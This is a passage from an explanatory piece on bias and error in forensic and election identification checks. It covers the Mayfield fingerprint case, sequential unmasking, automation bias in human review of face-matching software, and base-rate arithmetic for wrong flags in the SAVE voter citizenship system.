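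The same reasoning affected how examiners interpreted finer details, such as pores. Wieners had found one pair of tiny dots "very persuasive". The dots appeared in one of Mayfield's inked prints, but were missing from another taken the same day and from a set taken in 1985. Examiners counted blurry details that agreed with Mayfield's print and dismissed equally blurry ones that did not. Interpol's guidance suggests asking whether a difference in the same blurred area would have counted against the match.

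The effect of the rest of the context is harder to judge. Mayfield is Muslim and had represented a convicted terrorist. The laboratory knew neither fact when it made the match, but it knew both by the time the Spanish police objected. Wieners admitted that the laboratory might have been more sceptical if the suspect had been someone like the "Maytag Repairman", and the Inspector General concluded that knowing these facts probably helped stop examiners from reconsidering the match properly.

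Members of an international panel of fingerprint experts thought that knowing Green's conclusion had tainted the later checks. The Inspector General did not find enough evidence for this, partly because Kenneth Moses, a court-appointed outside expert, made the same mistake. That seems a weak reason, because Moses later described a shift "toward agreement with the Bureau's identification" and so must also have known the FBI's answer. Agreement was also the norm inside the laboratory. Wieners had not had to settle any dispute between an examiner and a verifier since becoming unit chief in 2001, although the unit had made thousands of identifications.

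### Linear sequential unmasking

Requiring examiners to record what they see before they look at the suspect's print would have exposed Green's changes. Dror and colleagues developed such a procedure, linear sequential unmasking, which controls the order in which an examiner receives information.

1. The examiner studies the questioned item alone, records its features and states how confident they are in that reading.
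2. The examiner sees the reference record and makes the comparison. The procedure limits changes to the first notes, and the examiner logs each one.
3. The examiner receives any other relevant information, such as an injury to the writer's hand, and logs any change of opinion that follows.

The method limits changes to an examiner's notes, whereas an earlier version allowed any change that was documented. Documentation makes a biased change visible but does not prevent it. A complete ban on changes would go too far, because a good reference record can help an examiner notice a real oversight. *Biased and Biasing* reports that the FBI moved towards a linear approach partly because of the Inspector General's findings on Mayfield.

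The method suits handwriting less well than fingerprints. Fingerprint examiners know in advance which features to mark, but a distinguishing feature of handwriting may be a habit that an examiner notices only after seeing several samples. NIST warns that strict limits could therefore exclude useful evidence, and that nobody has measured the trade-off. It still advises examiners to analyse the questioned writing first.

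NIST also recommends keeping irrelevant information from examiners altogether, and gives the example of a suicide note that the dead man's twin brother may have forged. The police file mentions the brother's debts, an inheritance, convictions for violence, and fingerprints on the note. The handwriting examiner needs only the note, samples of both men's writing, the fact that the samples date from about the same time, and the question to answer. Someone else can read the file and pass these on. The guidance draws on experience in firearms laboratories, where listing what examiners need and withholding the rest worked better than listing what they must not see.

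*Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* describes another safeguard, the evidence line-up, in which the examiner picks the right reference record from a group that includes decoys. This is difficult with signatures, because a decoy with a different name is easy to spot.

### What a ballot reviewer needs to see

NIST's test is whether a fact is relevant to the task, which is fairly clear for most of what appears on an envelope or a screen.

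| Fact | Does the comparison need it? | When to show it |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Partly, to make out the letters | With the signature |
| Address | No | After the comparison, to check whether someone else in the household signed by mistake |
| Party | No | Never |
| Voter's age | No, but the age of the reference record matters | Show the record's date instead |
| Reported illness or injury | Yes | After a first comparison |
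| Earlier rejection | No | Never, but add any signature the voter later confirmed to the reference records |
| First reviewer's decision | No | After the second reviewer has recorded one |

The voter's name is the hardest influence to manage, because hiding it would mean hiding the signature. The name can also suggest the voter's ethnicity, which seems to have affected the participants who judged Hispanic and White names in Washington. An office can at least avoid printing the name in large type next to the signature.

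A reviewer who knows that a voter's signature was rejected before will be readier to see a second mismatch as a pattern. But a poor reference record may have caused the first rejection, in which case the voter's genuine signature will fail against that record again. If the voter proved their identity last time, the signature from that envelope gives the reviewer a useful recent sample.

Knowing about a voter's illness can help a reviewer judge a signature, but it can also bias them. A stroke can change a signature, so a reviewer who doesn't know about it may reject a genuine one, while a reviewer who knows from the start may excuse any difference. Recording a first impression before reading the voter's note lets the reviewer see how much the note changed their judgment.

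A flag is also context, because a reviewer working through a pile of flagged envelopes knows that something raised doubts about each one and may look harder for differences than for similarities. Mixing in unflagged envelopes would hide which ones had been flagged.

Most of these changes take little work for an office that already shows reviewers scanned signatures, because it can crop the image and remove fields from the screen. Full sequential unmasking takes more time, because reviewers must first record the features of a signature before seeing the reference record. A screen like Miami-Dade's, which shows both signatures side by side, skips this step. If the step took two minutes per signature, doing it for all 23.9 million ballots that Washington voters cast in the ten elections would have taken about 800,000 hours. Doing it only for the roughly 280,000 envelopes that counties challenged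 as mismatched would have taken about 9,300 hours, spread over five years and every county in the state.

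## Does a person checking the machine do better than the machine alone?

Reviewers can show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence or their own correct judgement. This defeats the purpose of human review, because a reviewer who adopts the machine's answers can't catch its mistakes. People also reject the machine's answer when it is right. In experiments with accurate face-matching software, these rejections added more errors than automation bias did.

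Most of the evidence comes from photographs of faces. How far it applies to signatures depends heavily on how accurate the signature software is. With more accurate software, a reviewer has fewer errors to correct and more correct decisions that they could wrongly change.

### Giving up a right answer

The clearest way to measure automation bias is to have people judge each pair alone, then show them the machine's result and let them change their answer. The measure is the share of correct first answers that people change after seeing a wrong result. Without the first answer, a researcher can't tell whether the machine's result caused a mistake or the person would have made it anyway.

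Estévez-Almenzar, Baeza-Yates and Castillo used this design with 320 people in five European countries (*Human Response to Decision Support in Face Matching*, 2025). Each participant judged 30 pairs of photographs, 24 of which showed the same person. For most participants, a machine then suggested an answer and displayed a similarity score. The researchers set the machine to be right 95, 50 or 5 percent of the time, and gave some participants harder pairs than others.

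| Machine's accuracy | Ordinary pairs, before and after advice | Hard pairs, before and after advice |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 71% to 80% | 58% to 65% |
| 50% | 69% to 66% | 55% to 56% |
| 5% | 64% to 61% | 54% to 38% |

On the hard pairs, the accuracy of participants with the worst machine fell from 54 percent on their first answers to 38 percent on their final ones. They must have abandoned at least three in ten of their correct first answers, and more if they also corrected some wrong ones. On ordinary pairs, their accuracy fell by only 3 points with the same machine. Each group had just 20 people, whose scores varied widely, so the small changes in the table could be due to chance, but the 16-point drop is less likely to be.

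Participants who judged hard pairs could not recognise how bad the machine was even when it was wrong 95 percent of the time, an error rate no office would accept. They rated accurate and inaccurate machines as about equally useful, whereas participants who judged ordinary pairs could tell the difference. A reviewer's sense that the software is helpful is therefore least reliable on hard cases, where the reviewer most needs help.

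Advice could mislead people by distracting them from the faces or by changing how alike two faces must look before they call them a match. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, distinguished between these explanations in an experiment with 376 volunteers in Maryland. The volunteers rated 12 pairs of faces on a seven-point scale, from certain that the people were different to certain that they were the same. One group saw only the faces. Two other groups saw each pair with a label reading "same person" or "different people". The researchers told one of these groups that the labels came from a computer and the other that they came from a human. The labels were right half the time.

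Volunteers wrongly accepted 25 percent of the pairs of different people when the label was "same person", and 17 percent when it was "different people". They also correctly accepted more of the true pairs under the "same person" label, 72 percent against 66 percent. Overall accuracy hardly changed, and volunteers remained about as good at telling the two kinds of pair apart. The labels changed how readily they judged a pair to be the same person, shifting answers near the middle of the scale by as much as a full step. If the labels had distracted them, they would have become worse at comparing the pairs.

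The label had the same effect whether it supposedly came from a computer or a person, although 18 percent of volunteers asked about other people said they did not trust them to identify someone, compared with 8 percent of those asked about computers. Hiding the software's verdict from a second reviewer would therefore achieve little if that reviewer could still see the first reviewer's decision.

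### Aided people against the machine on its own

The experiments on advice leave open whether the person adds anything. Testing this requires comparing the person and machine working together against the machine alone. Carragher and Hancock (2022) made this comparison in five experiments with British adults, reported in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*. Participants first judged 84 pairs of faces unaided, then another 84 with the computer's verdict written on the screen. In half the pairs, both faces belonged to the same person.

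The researchers began with a real face-matching program, which classified every pair correctly. They reversed its answers on a few pairs to create errors for people to catch. In most of the experiments, they chose pairs whose scores were closest to the program's threshold, where a real system would be most likely to fail. They told participants to correct the computer when they thought it was wrong, and in four of the experiments also told them exactly how accurate it was.

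| Simulated system | System alone | People alone | People with the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 97.6% | 75.5% | 83.5% |
| Verdict and similarity score | 97.6% | 76.2% | 86.6% |
| Verdict only, less accurate | 92.9% | 76.6% | 84.0% |
| Verdict only, barely better than guessing | 54.8% | 73.9% | 73.6% |
| Wrong only on pairs that people find easy | 90.5% | 75.3% | 82.9% |
| Wrong only on pairs that people find hard | 90.5% | 76.5% | 83.1% |

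People improved with every accurate system, but on average never matched the system's own accuracy. Control groups who judged the second set without help did not improve, so practice doesn't explain the gains. Adding the similarity score made no statistically significant difference. It also didn't matter whether participants knew the system's accuracy, which the researchers tested by repeating the trials of the 92.9 and 54.8 percent systems without revealing it.

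Wrong verdicts lowered participants' accuracy even with the system that should have been easiest to correct, which failed only on easy pairs. Unaided people had got each of those pairs right at least 89 percent of the time. Participants also rejected many of the system's correct verdicts. Carragher and Hancock had expected them to fix the obvious mistakes, accept the other verdicts and beat the machine.

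Deferring to an accurate machine is usually sensible. Suppose a person is right 75 percent of the time, the system is right 97.6 percent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. When they disagree, the system is right in about 93 percent of cases, so a reviewer who always defers loses a few correct answers but gains many more. However, that reviewer adds nothing to the system's decisions, and the office could save money by removing the review.

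The same research group later tested 160 Americans on an easier set of faces, with a simulated system that was right on 38 of 40 pairs. Participants scored 82.2 percent alone and 91.3 percent with the system, while the system alone scored 95 percent. Those who had said they trusted the system improved more than those who had not, but they also accepted more of its mistakes. On the pairs the system got wrong, both groups were right about 78 percent of the time without its help. When they saw its wrong answer, those who trusted it were right 53 percent of the time and the others 67 percent.

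Of the 160 participants, 37 beat the system, and 15 of those made no mistakes. People who equalled or beat it tended to be better at matching faces to begin with. Selecting reviewers for skill therefore looks promising, but the test was short, with 40 pairs and two planted errors, so one lucky answer could separate a person who beat the system from one who equalled it. Participants knew that the system was 95 percent accurate, but most did not expect to improve on it, and on average they predicted that they would score 81.5 percent with its help.

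### The condition for a useful check

These results follow from simple arithmetic about how often a reviewer repairs a decision and how often the reviewer spoils one. Let *e* be the share of cases the machine gets wrong, *c* the share of those errors that the reviewer catches, and *w* the share of the machine's correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overturns. Missed errors make up *e*(1 − *c*) of all cases, and errors the reviewer introduces make up (1 − *e*)*w*. The error rate after review is therefore:

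*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*

Suppose the machine is wrong in 2 percent of cases, and the reviewer catches half its errors but overturns 2 percent of its correct outputs. In 10,000 cases, the machine makes 200 mistakes and the reviewer fixes 100 of them. But the reviewer also wrongly overturns 196 of the 9,800 correct outputs. The office ends up with 296 mistakes, or 2.96 percent, which is worse than the machine alone.

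Review reduces errors only when *ec* is greater than (1 − *e*)*w*, which means the catch rate divided by the spoiling rate must exceed the machine's ratio of correct to wrong outputs. The table applies this condition to a reviewer who catches half of the machine's errors.

| Machine's error rate | Correct outputs per error | Review helps if the reviewer spoils fewer than |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 50% of correct outputs |
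| 20% | 4 | 12.5% |
| 5% | 19 | 2.6% |
| 2% | 49 | 1.0% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 0.05% |

The 160 Americans did worse than their system would have done alone. The system was wrong on 5 percent of pairs, while their total error rate was 8.7 percent. They caught about 56 percent of the system's errors, but they must also have overturned about 6.8 percent of its correct verdicts. At that catch rate, they would have needed to overturn fewer than 2.9 percent to improve on the system.

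The British participants did worse. Those who saw only verdicts from the 97.6 percent accurate system must have overturned between 14 and 17 percent of the correct ones, however they handled the wrong ones. Even if they had caught every error, they would have had to overturn less than 2.4 percent of the correct verdicts to be more accurate than the system alone.

The error rate that matters is the one among the cases reviewers see. A system that is wrong in 2 percent of all cases may be wrong in half of those it flags. In that case, a reviewer who sees only flags reduces errors as long as they catch a larger share of the wrong flags than they overturn of the right ones. This is far easier than reducing errors by reviewing every case, which is a reason to send reviewers doubtful cases rather than have them recheck everything. But reviewers will probably catch a smaller share of errors in doubtful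 cases, because those are hard for people too, so an office can't rely on a catch rate measured on ordinary cases.

The formula also gives every mistake equal weight. An office that cares more about one kind of mistake should count false rejections and false acceptances separately.

### Picking a face from a list

In a one-to-many search, a person's accuracy can't be compared with the machine's alone, because the software returns a list of candidates and someone has to choose, so that person's accuracy limits the whole system. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested how well people choose from lists like those that Australian passport staff use to find people applying under a second name. Software searched more than a million passport photographs and returned the eight faces most similar to each applicant's. In half the lists,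 the researchers replaced the least similar face with the applicant's own earlier photograph. Viewers had 18 seconds to decide whether the applicant was in the list and, if so, which face it was.

Passport staff who reviewed such lists in their daily work answered correctly 48.1 percent of the time, and untrained people 47.6 percent. Answering "not there" every time would have scored 50 percent but never caught a duplicate. Seven specialist facial examiners scored 69.1 percent. They picked the wrong face less often than the other groups but were just as likely to say that an applicant on the list was missing.

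Years in the job did not predict accuracy. Passport employees' accuracy ranged from 20 to 85 percent, so choosing reviewers by test would probably achieve more than waiting for them to improve with experience. The examiners' results suggest that training and feedback may also help, but the study can't show how much because it included only seven examiners, who may have been unusually able to begin with.

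The large database made the task harder, as it did in the Mayfield case. White and colleagues estimate that, in conditions like those in their study, human errors cut a system's accuracy to about half of what tests of the software alone suggest.

The order of a list can also influence the person reading it. Dror and Wertheim (2011), in *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, found that automated fingerprint systems affect examiners' conclusions, in some ways more than in others. In a study Dror's team published in 2012, 23 fingerprint examiners received 3,680 candidate lists, a total of 55,200 comparisons, as part of their normal casework. The researchers had changed where the matching print appeared. According to *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, examiners spent more time on whichever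 print was at the top and were more likely to call it a match, whether or not it was one.

That paper's own test of laypeople gave a more mixed result for randomly assigned scores. Participants rated the lookalike with the highest score, 98, as most like the robber, at 4.2 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6 and 3.2 for the men with scores of 90 and 84. But they picked all three about equally often as the culprit. Almost three-quarters of the participants wrongly accused somebody.

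### Rare mismatches

Laboratory tests usually make half the pairs mismatches, a much higher share than an office sees. People are more likely to miss things that seldom occur, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In one experiment on faces, viewers missed a quarter of the mismatched pairs when half the pairs were mismatched, but nearly half of them when a tenth were. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues cite this result in *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches* (2024), and note that other researchers have found the effect in professionals too.

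Real mismatches are rarer still. White and colleagues cite an estimate that one passport application in 400 is fraudulent. At that rate, the 180 lists that each passport employee judged in their study would have contained, on average, less than one fraud. Researchers therefore use unrealistic proportions, and an office's reviewers may miss more frauds than the published error rates suggest. Reviewers may also catch a smaller share of the software's mistakes as it improves, because they get less practice at noticing mistakes and have less reason to expect any.

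Mueller and colleagues tested how people use advice when mismatches are rare. They made 160 pairs of male faces to reflect London's ethnic mix, and only 16 of the pairs were mismatches. Participants, all Londoners, judged each pair without help and then again with advice from a real face-matching system. One group saw its similarity score, and the other saw only "match" or "mismatch". The system was right on every pair, so overruling it could never improve a decision.

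No participant reached 100 percent. Both groups improved about equally at telling matches from mismatches, but the people who saw only the system's verdict leaned further towards answering "match" and so risked missing more impostors. Because they couldn't see the system's score, they also changed their confidence about equally whether the score was near the threshold or far from it. The group that saw scores gave less weight to those near the threshold. Mueller and colleagues therefore recommend showing a score.

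This seems to conflict with Carragher and Hancock's finding that a score added nothing. But their participants could answer only "same" or "different", while Mueller's used a six-point scale that recorded changes in confidence. In both experiments, the score did not improve people's ability to tell the pairs apart. It helped by giving people a better-placed cut-off, which matters most when one kind of pair is much more common than the other.

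### Combining separate judgements

A person can still improve on a very accurate machine if the two judge each case separately and a formula combines their answers, usually as a weighted average. This method is called fusion. Carragher and Hancock describe earlier research in which fusion was more accurate than either people or algorithms alone. They suggest that it might avoid the problems in their own experiments, where participants had to judge the faces and also decide how much weight to give the computer's answer.

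Under the two-curve model from the discussion of signature viewers, a weaker judge can improve a stronger one's decisions. Skill in this model is the distance between the centres of the curves, which is 3.96 standard deviations for the 97.6 percent accurate system and 1.67 for the average unaided participant. If their errors are independent, the best weighting of their judgements gives a combined distance of 4.30 (the square root of 3.96² + 1.67²) and lowers the error rate from 2.4 to 1.6 percent. But participants who saw the same system's verdicts and made the final decision themselves had an error rate of 16.5 percent.

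A second opinion is useful only where it can differ from the first. If a blurred photograph misleads both the person and the software, their agreement is little evidence that they are right. In the model, the person stops adding anything once the correlation between their errors and the software's reaches about 0.42. Faces that are hard for software also tend to be hard for people. For pairs showing the same person, Carragher and Hancock found a correlation of 0.56 between the software's scores and the share of people who answered correctly. The correlation was weaker for mismatched pairs, at 0.27 in absolute value. These figures use averages over many people, and a single reviewer's errors include more random noise, so combining the two judgments might still help. But the gain would be smaller than the model predicts for independent errors.

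A reviewer who sees the machine's answer no longer judges independently, even if the two would otherwise have made different mistakes. Suppose software wrongly flags 200 of 10,000 genuine signatures, and a reviewer who did not see the flags would wrongly reject 5 percent of those 200. Ten voters would fail both checks. If the reviewer instead sees the flags, defers to them half the time and judges the rest alone, about 105 voters would fail both. Each voter's file shows two findings of mismatch in either case.

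People do not always defer to the machine. Carragher and Hancock's participants ignored the system that was barely better than guessing, even when they had not been told its accuracy. Judges also often depart from computed advice. Kentucky began requiring judges to consider a computed risk assessment when setting bail in 2011, and their decisions changed at first but then drifted back towards their old habits. Over-reliance may therefore be a smaller problem among experienced officials than the laboratory results imply. But judges have authority and a settled way of working, which a temporary worker checking signatures at speed lacks, and resisting advice helps only when the advice is wrong.

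### Judging first, hiding the score and shuffling the list

Fusion requires the reviewer to record an answer before seeing the machine's, an order similar to the one forensic examiners follow under sequential unmasking. Recording the first answer lets an office see how often the machine changes reviewers' minds, but it doesn't stop them from changing their minds for bad reasons. Participants in the European experiment always answered first, and they still abandoned many correct answers on the hard pairs.

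Advice on earlier cases can also affect the answers reviewers give on later cases before seeing the machine's verdict. In Mueller's experiment, the group that saw bare verdicts leaned increasingly towards "match" in their unaided answers as well, and most of the change happened early in the test. They had presumably learned from the verdicts that mismatches were rare. Delaying the machine's answers until the end of a batch would prevent this within the batch, but reviewers will eventually learn from the work itself how rare mismatches are.

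An office that collects first answers should therefore decide in advance how to handle disagreements between the person and the machine. It could send those cases to another reviewer who has seen neither answer, instead of asking the first reviewer to reconsider. Carragher and Hancock say that any system that combines the two answers would still need a way for people to report obvious machine failures. Otherwise, a weighted average could override a reviewer who notices that the software compared the wrong photograph.

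Mueller and colleagues advise showing reviewers the score, but they compared showing it with giving only a verdict, not with hiding it. The office could therefore hide the score during the first judgement without contradicting their advice, then reveal it with the threshold once the reviewer has answered. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* recommends hiding such numbers altogether or revealing them only after the reviewer has recorded a decision.

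For candidate lists, the paper suggests shuffling the order, showing faces one at a time, and adding decoys, such as lookalikes who had died before the crime, to expose wrong choices. Shuffling hides the software's ranking, which carries real information, so reviewers have to give every candidate the same attention. Shorter lists would reduce that work, and Carragher and Hancock cite research in which both novices and professionals made more errors as lists grew longer. But a shorter list is more likely to leave out the right person. In a US government test on 1.6 million police photographs, the software that White and colleagues used left the right face out of its top eight about one time in ten, so a reviewer who saw only those eight could not have found it.

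## How many flags are wrong when true mismatches are rare?

Reviewers need some idea of the wrong-flag share (the share of flagged cases that turn out to be genuine or eligible). It depends on the system's error rates and on the base rate, which is the share of all cases checked that are truly not genuine or not eligible. When the base rate is very low, even a system that makes few mistakes can be wrong about most of the people it flags.

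### Counting the people behind the flags

Suppose an agency checks a million people, of whom 100 are ineligible. Its system flags 90 percent of ineligible people and wrongly flags 1 percent of eligible ones. It therefore flags 90 of the 100 ineligible people and 9,999 of the 999,900 eligible ones, so about 99 percent of its flags are wrong.

Now suppose the agency runs the same system on a million people of whom 100,000 are ineligible. The system flags 90,000 ineligible people and 9,000 eligible ones, so only 9 percent of the flags are wrong. Its error rates have not changed, but there are far more ineligible people to find.

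Bayes' rule, the standard method for working out how likely something is in light of a piece of evidence, turns this count into a formula. Let *b* be the base rate, *r* the false rejection rate (the share of eligible people the system flags) and *a* the false acceptance rate (the share of ineligible people it lets through). Wrong flags make up (1 − *b*)*r* of all cases and right flags make up *b*(1 − *a*), so:

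wrong-flag share = (1 − *b*)*r* / [(1 − *b*)*r* + *b*(1 − *a*)]

The table applies the formula to systems that catch 90 percent of ineligible people but differ in how often they flag eligible ones.

| Share of people who are ineligible | Flags 1 in 100 eligible people | Flags 1 in 1,000 | Flags 1 in 25,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 9% wrong | 1% | 0.04% |
| 1 in 100 | 52% | 10% | 0.4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 92% | 53% | 4% |
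| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 92% | 31% |

About half the flags are wrong when the false rejection rate is close to the base rate. An agency looking for something that affects one person in 10,000 therefore needs a system that wrongly flags far fewer than one eligible person in 10,000. Judgements about handwriting are much less reliable than that. Even the professional examiners in the FBI-funded study wrongly excluded the true writer in 1.1 percent of their answers. Exact comparisons of database fields can be much more accurate.

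Overall accuracy is a poor guide when the base rate is low. The system in the first example correctly classifies 99 percent of the million people. An agency that flagged nobody would correctly classify 99.99 percent of them but find no ineligible people.

### How SAVE checks a voter

The US government's SAVE system (Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements) now checks voter rolls for noncitizens, who are very rare there. U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) runs the system, which was originally built to help agencies check whether immigrants applying for benefits were eligible. According to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, a user entered one person's name, birth date and immigration number, and SAVE searched federal databases. If it reported a noncitizen or could not confirm an immigrant's citizenship, election offices had to request a second, manual search.

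The Campaign Legal Center's *What Is the SAVE System?* traces the change to an executive order of March 25, 2025, which directed the department to give states free access for checking voters. USCIS announced the overhaul that May. The new version can look people up by Social Security number, which nearly all citizens have, so it can check people who never had an immigration file. States can also submit whole voter rolls at once. Michigan Public's *Trump's SAVE tool is looking for noncitizen voters* (2025) reports that states had run 47 million voters through the system by December 2025, and describes wide criticism that the department had published little about the system's accuracy.

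The overhaul changed the base rate as well as the software. Noncitizens are common among immigrants who apply for benefits, as in the top rows of the table, but rare on voter rolls, which belong near the bottom row or below it.

SAVE can wrongly flag a citizen by linking the voter to somebody else's record, for example after a clerk mistypes a digit. It can also find the right person's record when that record is out of date, which seems to be the more important problem. The Social Security Administration records citizenship when someone applies for a number, and it often has not learned of a later naturalisation. An immigrant who got a number as a student and became a citizen fifteen years later may still be listed as a noncitizen. The fact-checking organisation PolitiFact cites these outdated entries as a reason for wrong flags. Brian Broderick, who leads the USCIS division that oversees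 SAVE, acknowledged to The Texas Tribune that the system can't always find the most current citizenship information.

Other citizens have gaps in their records. Children can become citizens automatically when a parent naturalises, and many never apply for a certificate, so immigration files may hold no proof of their status. Social Security did not consistently record citizenship until about 1981, so its files on many older Americans are incomplete. The Institute for Responsive Government's *An Updated Federal System to Verify Voter Citizenship* (2025) warned soon after the overhaul that the records miss some citizens.

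A stricter matching threshold can't correct a stale record. The name, birth date and number all agree because the record belongs to the voter.

### Eighteen flags in 100,000

In December 2026 the Bipartisan Policy Center, a think tank, published the first systematic study of SAVE's results on voter rolls. *1 in 5 ‘potential noncitizens’ flagged by DHS database are citizens* (Stella, 2026) reports that SAVE flagged 0.018 percent of the voters it checked and that 22 percent of those flagged turned out to be citizens. If both figures describe the same voters, SAVE flagged about 18 per 100,000, of whom about 4 were citizens, which implies a false rejection rate of about 1 in 25,000.

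The two figures may have different denominators. *Disputed federal tool used to check voter citizenship is unreliable* (Nissenbaum, 2026) reports that the one-in-five finding comes from four jurisdictions for which the researchers had detailed data. Stella gives the 0.018 percent as a share of the millions of voters checked, which may be a larger group. If the four jurisdictions had unusually many or few flags, multiplying the two percentages would give the wrong answer.

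Texas offers a rough check on the national estimate of 4 wrong flags per 100,000 voters, because its flag count and its share of wrong flags both describe one state. SAVE flagged 2,724 people there, on a roll of about 18 million, and Stella reports that over a fifth were citizens. That is 15 flags per 100,000 voters, at least 3 of them wrong. The Texas Tribune counted about 4,200 flagged people among 35 million registered voters in seven states, or 12 flags per 100,000. The national estimate is therefore plausible even if its two parts come from different groups.

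SAVE's error rate of one in five is a share of the people it flags, as News From The States' *After DHS flagged possible noncitizen voters* (2026) correctly puts it. The subtitle of Nissenbaum's article instead says that SAVE "improperly flags at least one in five voters as noncitizens", which would mean at least 20,000 wrong flags for every 100,000 people, about 5,000 times the actual number. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and apply the false rejection rate of 1 in 25,000 to the people flagged. If an official has a list of 18 flagged names, about four of them belong to citizens.

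Accuracy claims for SAVE can cause the same confusion. USCIS cut its published accuracy figure from 99 to 98 percent, and the figure covers only manual checks, according to The Washington Times (2026). Rosemary Jenks of the Immigration Accountability Project, a group that defends the system, told the newspaper that 98 percent was good for a government program. If SAVE wrongly flagged 2 percent of all citizens, it would produce 2,000 wrong flags per 100,000 voters, far more than it does. But the 98 percent figure can't show that 98 percent of SAVE's flags are right.

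### Why the wrong-flag share is probably higher

The Bipartisan Policy Center says the true number of misidentified citizens is likely higher than it found. Officials usually learn that a flag is wrong when somebody finds proof of citizenship, so the 14 people in 100,000 who remain under suspicion include both noncitizens and citizens whose proof nobody has found yet. If half of those 14 were citizens, 61 percent of flags would be wrong.

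Local results vary widely, and they depend partly on how hard officials looked.

| Place | Flagged | Found to be citizens |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | 2,724 | More than a fifth |
| Travis County, Texas, first reports | 97 | 11 |
| Travis County, later court filing or comment | 97 | 65 |
| Duval County, Texas | 3 | 3 |
| Boone County, Missouri | 74 | More than half |

The news site The Fulcrum reported that 11 of the 97 voters flagged in Travis County had already given the state proof of citizenship. The county later put the number at 65 in a filing that urged the Department of Homeland Security to stop using SAVE on voters, according to The Washington Times. At least 11 percent of the flags were therefore wrong by the first count, and at least 67 percent by the second. The county may have checked more records before the filing.

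The Texas Tribune reported the results from Boone and Duval counties, and found at least 87 wrong flags across 29 Texas counties. Boone County's result is too far from the national figure for chance to explain. If each of its 74 flags had a 22 percent probability of being wrong, more than half would be wrong less than one time in a million. Boone may have more naturalised citizens with outdated records, fewer noncitizens on its roll, or staff who followed up more cases.

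Officials can also overlook the uncertainty when they report the results. The Georgia State Election Board's *DHS Report* (2026) lists 2,549 "noncitizen registrants" identified through SAVE by June 22, 2026. If Georgia's flags were wrong as often as those in the four jurisdictions, about 560 of these people would be citizens.

### How rare are noncitizens on the rolls?

The formula needs a base rate, but nobody has a complete list of noncitizens on voter rolls. The best evidence comes from audits in which staff followed up individual cases. *Evaluating How the USCIS SAVE System Performs in Practice* (Friedman and Orey, 2026) cites an audit by Utah that found 27 noncitizens and another 25 likely ones among more than 2 million voter records, or at most 2.6 per 100,000. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Modernizing Voter List Maintenance* (2025) also reports that audits find very few noncitizens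 registered to vote.

A much higher estimate comes from the Census Bureau's *Noncitizen Voting in the 2020 Election* (2026), which linked voting records to government files. It classified over 24,000 voters as noncitizens and over 128 million as citizens, or about 19 noncitizens per 100,000, and left 32 million records unanalysed. President Trump used the paper to support false claims of widespread noncitizen voting. Wang and Joffe-Block's *Experts raise alarms over Census Bureau report Trump is touting* (2026) reported that a Trump-aligned think tank had ties to the paper.

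Even if accurate, 24,000 people are a tiny share of voters. The estimate also has the same weakness as the flags, because it rests on linked records, and linking errors matter most when the thing counted is rare. If the linkage misclassified 1 citizen in 25,000, the rate implied for SAVE, those errors would account for about 5,100 of the 24,000 noncitizen voters. A rate of 1 in 5,300 would account for all of them. For Utah, the bureau counted about 100 noncitizens who voted in 2020, roughly twice as many as the state's audit found on its whole roll in 2026. The comparison isn't exact because the roll changed in those six years, but it gives some reason to doubt the higher figure.

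### A second check with different records

A second check reduces the share of wrong flags most when it uses records that do not share the first check's errors. Texas requires people to prove citizenship or lawful presence when they get a driver's licence, and keeps copies of the documents. But the Secretary of State's office sent the 2,724 names to counties without comparing them with the licence records, The Fulcrum reported. The office later asked the licensing department to compare them.

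Suppose 4 of every 18 flags are wrong and licence records clear half of those 4 voters. Of the 16 flags that remain, 2 are wrong, so the wrong-flag share falls from 22 to 12.5 percent before any voter receives a letter. Reviewers can safely use licence files to clear a voter but not to confirm a flag. A copy of a U.S. passport proves citizenship, whereas a copy of a green card proves only that the person was a noncitizen on the day they applied for the licence. Treating the green card as confirmation would repeat SAVE's mistake of relying on an old record, and the voter's file would then seem to contain two independent findings.

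### The case for SAVE as a first screen

The Bipartisan Policy Center concluded that SAVE performs poorly as the only test of citizenship but is useful as an initial screen. Jack Friedman, the study's lead author, said that SAVE's noncitizen results "need to be carefully vetted with additional information." SAVE leaves staff about 18 of every 100,000 voters to investigate, which supports this view. The SAVE Act, a bill unrelated to the system despite the shared name, would instead require people to show documents when they register, putting the burden of proof on a great many citizens in order to find a few noncitizens.

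Nobody checks the voters the screen passes, so its false acceptance rate is unknown, although an office could estimate it by submitting people whose status it already knows. The screen's benefit depends on what happens to the 18, since a citizen who misses the letter asking for proof can lose their registration. The acceptable number of such losses for each noncitizen found can't be calculated from Bayes' rule alone, because it depends on how harmful each type of error is.

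Some local officials see no value in the system. Bobby Gonzalez, the elections administrator in Duval County, where all three flagged voters were citizens, told The Texas Tribune, "I really find no merit in any of this". Three cases are too few to judge a national system, but a small county gains little from a screen that finds no noncitizens when it still has to contact the flagged voters.

In another paper released in December 2026, the Bipartisan Policy Center suggested replacing SAVE in the long run with a system that the Social Security Administration created in 2004 to verify new voters. That system does not check citizenship now, and Congress would have to authorise adding that check. Stella reports that the center thinks the system could be more accurate and less exposed to political shifts. It could be more accurate only if the agency also updated its files, because a check against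 the same Social Security entries would flag many of the same naturalised citizens.

### The lawsuits and the Supreme Court's order

Advocacy groups including the League of Women Voters sued over the changes to SAVE. In March 2026, voting rights groups and some Texas voters brought a separate case over the state's failure to check its licence records first, according to The Fulcrum. The Texas suit concerns how an office uses flags, not whether SAVE may produce them, so a ruling for SAVE would not necessarily settle it.

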